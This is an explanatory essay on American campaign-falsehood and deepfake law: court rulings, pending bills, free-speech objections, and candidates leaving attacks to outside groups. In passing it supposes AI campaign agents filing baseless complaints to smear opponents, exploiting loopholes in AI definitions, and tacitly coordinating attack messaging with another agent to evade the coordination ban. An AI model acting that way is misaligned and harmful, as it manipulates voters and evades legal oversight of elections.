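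An American experiment suggests that removing political ads may not change voters much. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) randomly chose some of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users and hid political ads from them for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates. But the rest of the country still saw ads, so the experiment couldn't show how campaigns would behave if they had to reach everyone in some other way.

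### American law up to December 2026

American courts give campaign falsehoods strong protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military honors, and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected. Governments can still punish falsehoods that amount to defamation or fraud. In 2014, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states applied the strictest test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary, to a Minnesota law against knowingly false claims about ballot measures.

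The same court applied the test again in August 2026 in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (Stras, 2026). Minnesota had banned knowingly false statements intended to stop people from voting, and a group that disputed whether some released felons could vote feared prosecution. Judge Stras wrote that the state could have told those felons their rights directly, since it knows who they are and how to reach them. The law was also lopsided, because it banned telling felons they couldn't vote but didn't ban telling 16-year-olds they could.

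Deepfake laws have fared little better. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down California's broadest one in an *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, but he considered the law viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one. The law also let almost anyone who received a fake sue over it.

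| Law | What it restricted | What courts did |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Deceptive fakes likely to harm a candidate or confidence in the result | Struck it down, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms' hosting of unlabeled political deepfakes | Struck it down, August 2025; appeal still open in March 2026 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Reckless distribution of deceptive media about candidates | Struck it down, January 2026 |
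| Montana SB 25 | Negative AI-made ads without a disclaimer | Blocked it for the plaintiffs only, September 2026 |
| Minnesota's deepfake law | Deepfakes within 90 days of an election meant to hurt a candidate or sway the result | Left it in force while lawsuits continue |
| Minnesota's voting-information law | Knowingly false statements meant to stop people from voting | Ordered a block for the group that sued, August 2026 |

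Particle News' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban* reports that Judge Mendez struck down California's platform law for a different reason, relying only on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF to California* (2026) urged the appeals court to uphold that decision.

Hawaii's election deepfake law covered ads that showed people doing things they never did (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). A judge found that the law discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026).

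Montana's case began when three candidates complained about flyers in which a political committee had altered photographs of candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The judge's order let the committee use its AI-generated ads in the general election, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*.

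Courts have declined to block Minnesota's deepfake law in two lawsuits, both times on procedural grounds and without deciding whether the law is constitutional. In one, a state legislator had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, and the appeals court counted the delay against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In the other, a judge found that the social media company X hadn't shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025).

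These rulings make it hard to use the law to discourage attacks in particular. A label required only on harmful deepfakes might push an agent toward positive messages, but Mendez objected to that one-sidedness. A rule that also covered flattering fakes would stand a better chance in court but do less to change the agent's tone. A Brazilian-style right of reply would also face trouble, since the U.S. Supreme Court in 1974 struck down a Florida law giving candidates a right to reply in newspapers.

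There were no federal rules on AI in elections as of September 2026, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. The AI Ads Act, which Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced in July, would ban using AI to fraudulently misrepresent candidates, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026). A broader bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced in June, would make platforms remove deepfakes that the person shown hadn't licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December.

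The gaps between state laws matter because Congress hasn't passed a law on campaign deepfakes. Louisiana's warning requirement, for example, doesn't cover candidates for federal office, so an agent could run a deepfake without a label in a House race but would have to label it in a race for governor.

### The free-speech objection

Judges who strike down laws against false campaign claims are concerned that whoever decides which claims are false may be wrong or may want one side to win. Suppose officials review 100 attack ads, of which 10 are false. They catch 8 of the false ads and wrongly rule against 5 of the 90 honest ones. Even with this fairly low error rate, 5 of the 13 ads they punish, or 38 percent, are honest.

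Campaigns would also censor themselves. A claim that a mayor steered contracts to a friend may be true but hard to prove before Election Day, so a cautious lawyer would cut it. Voters would lose some of the information that made them better off in Polborn and Yi's model.

Complaints can be used as attacks. Judge Stras worried that opponents would bring cases to damage a group politically. In Montana, the commissioner investigated the flyers and later said he would dismiss the complaints. An agent with access to the complaint form would have reason to report every effective ad against its candidate, whether or not the ad was true, and then tell voters that the candidate's opponent was under investigation. Baseless complaints would need to carry some penalty, though it might discourage honest ones too.

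*Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) raises a practical problem with laws about AI itself. A narrow definition of AI lets a campaign tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one may restrict ordinary photo editing. An agent would find the loopholes in a narrow definition faster than people do. It wouldn't need to understand the law, because the messages that happened to fall outside the definition would score better in its tests.

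The usual alternative is to answer false speech with true speech, and Mendez also suggested that California could fund education or rely on fact-checking. This works well against a claim that circulates for weeks but poorly against a deepfake that appears the night before the vote, the case that Public Citizen's *Tracker* stresses. Even a quick correction may not win back the votes that a false claim gained, as the French survey of Le Pen's claims suggests. The case for legal limits is therefore strongest for late, specific and checkable falsehoods, such as a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from the race. Mendez thought a law limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote might be constitutional, but Stras's ruling makes even that uncertain in Minnesota.

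### Pushing attacks onto outside groups

Rules that apply only to candidates give them a reason to leave attacks and false claims to others. American candidates must state that they approve their ads, but outside groups only have to identify themselves. In Britain, a winner can usually keep the seat if someone else made the false statement without the consent of the candidate or election agent. Attacks by outside groups already cause candidates less backlash than their own attacks do, so these rules give candidates a further reason to rely on such groups.

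US law forbids a group to coordinate its ads with a candidate, but the ban rests on the assumption that coordination requires some kind of contact. Two agents that read the same polls and watched each other's public ads could divide the work without communicating. Moss's agent would praise Moss, and the group's agent would notice that nobody was attacking Hale and find that attacks now added the most votes.

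South Australia avoids part of this problem by holding anyone who authorizes a misleading ad responsible, candidate or not. An American law aimed specifically at outside groups would be harder to defend. AB 2839 let candidates post labeled deepfakes of themselves but barred other people from posting deceptive ones, and Mendez counted that difference against the statute.
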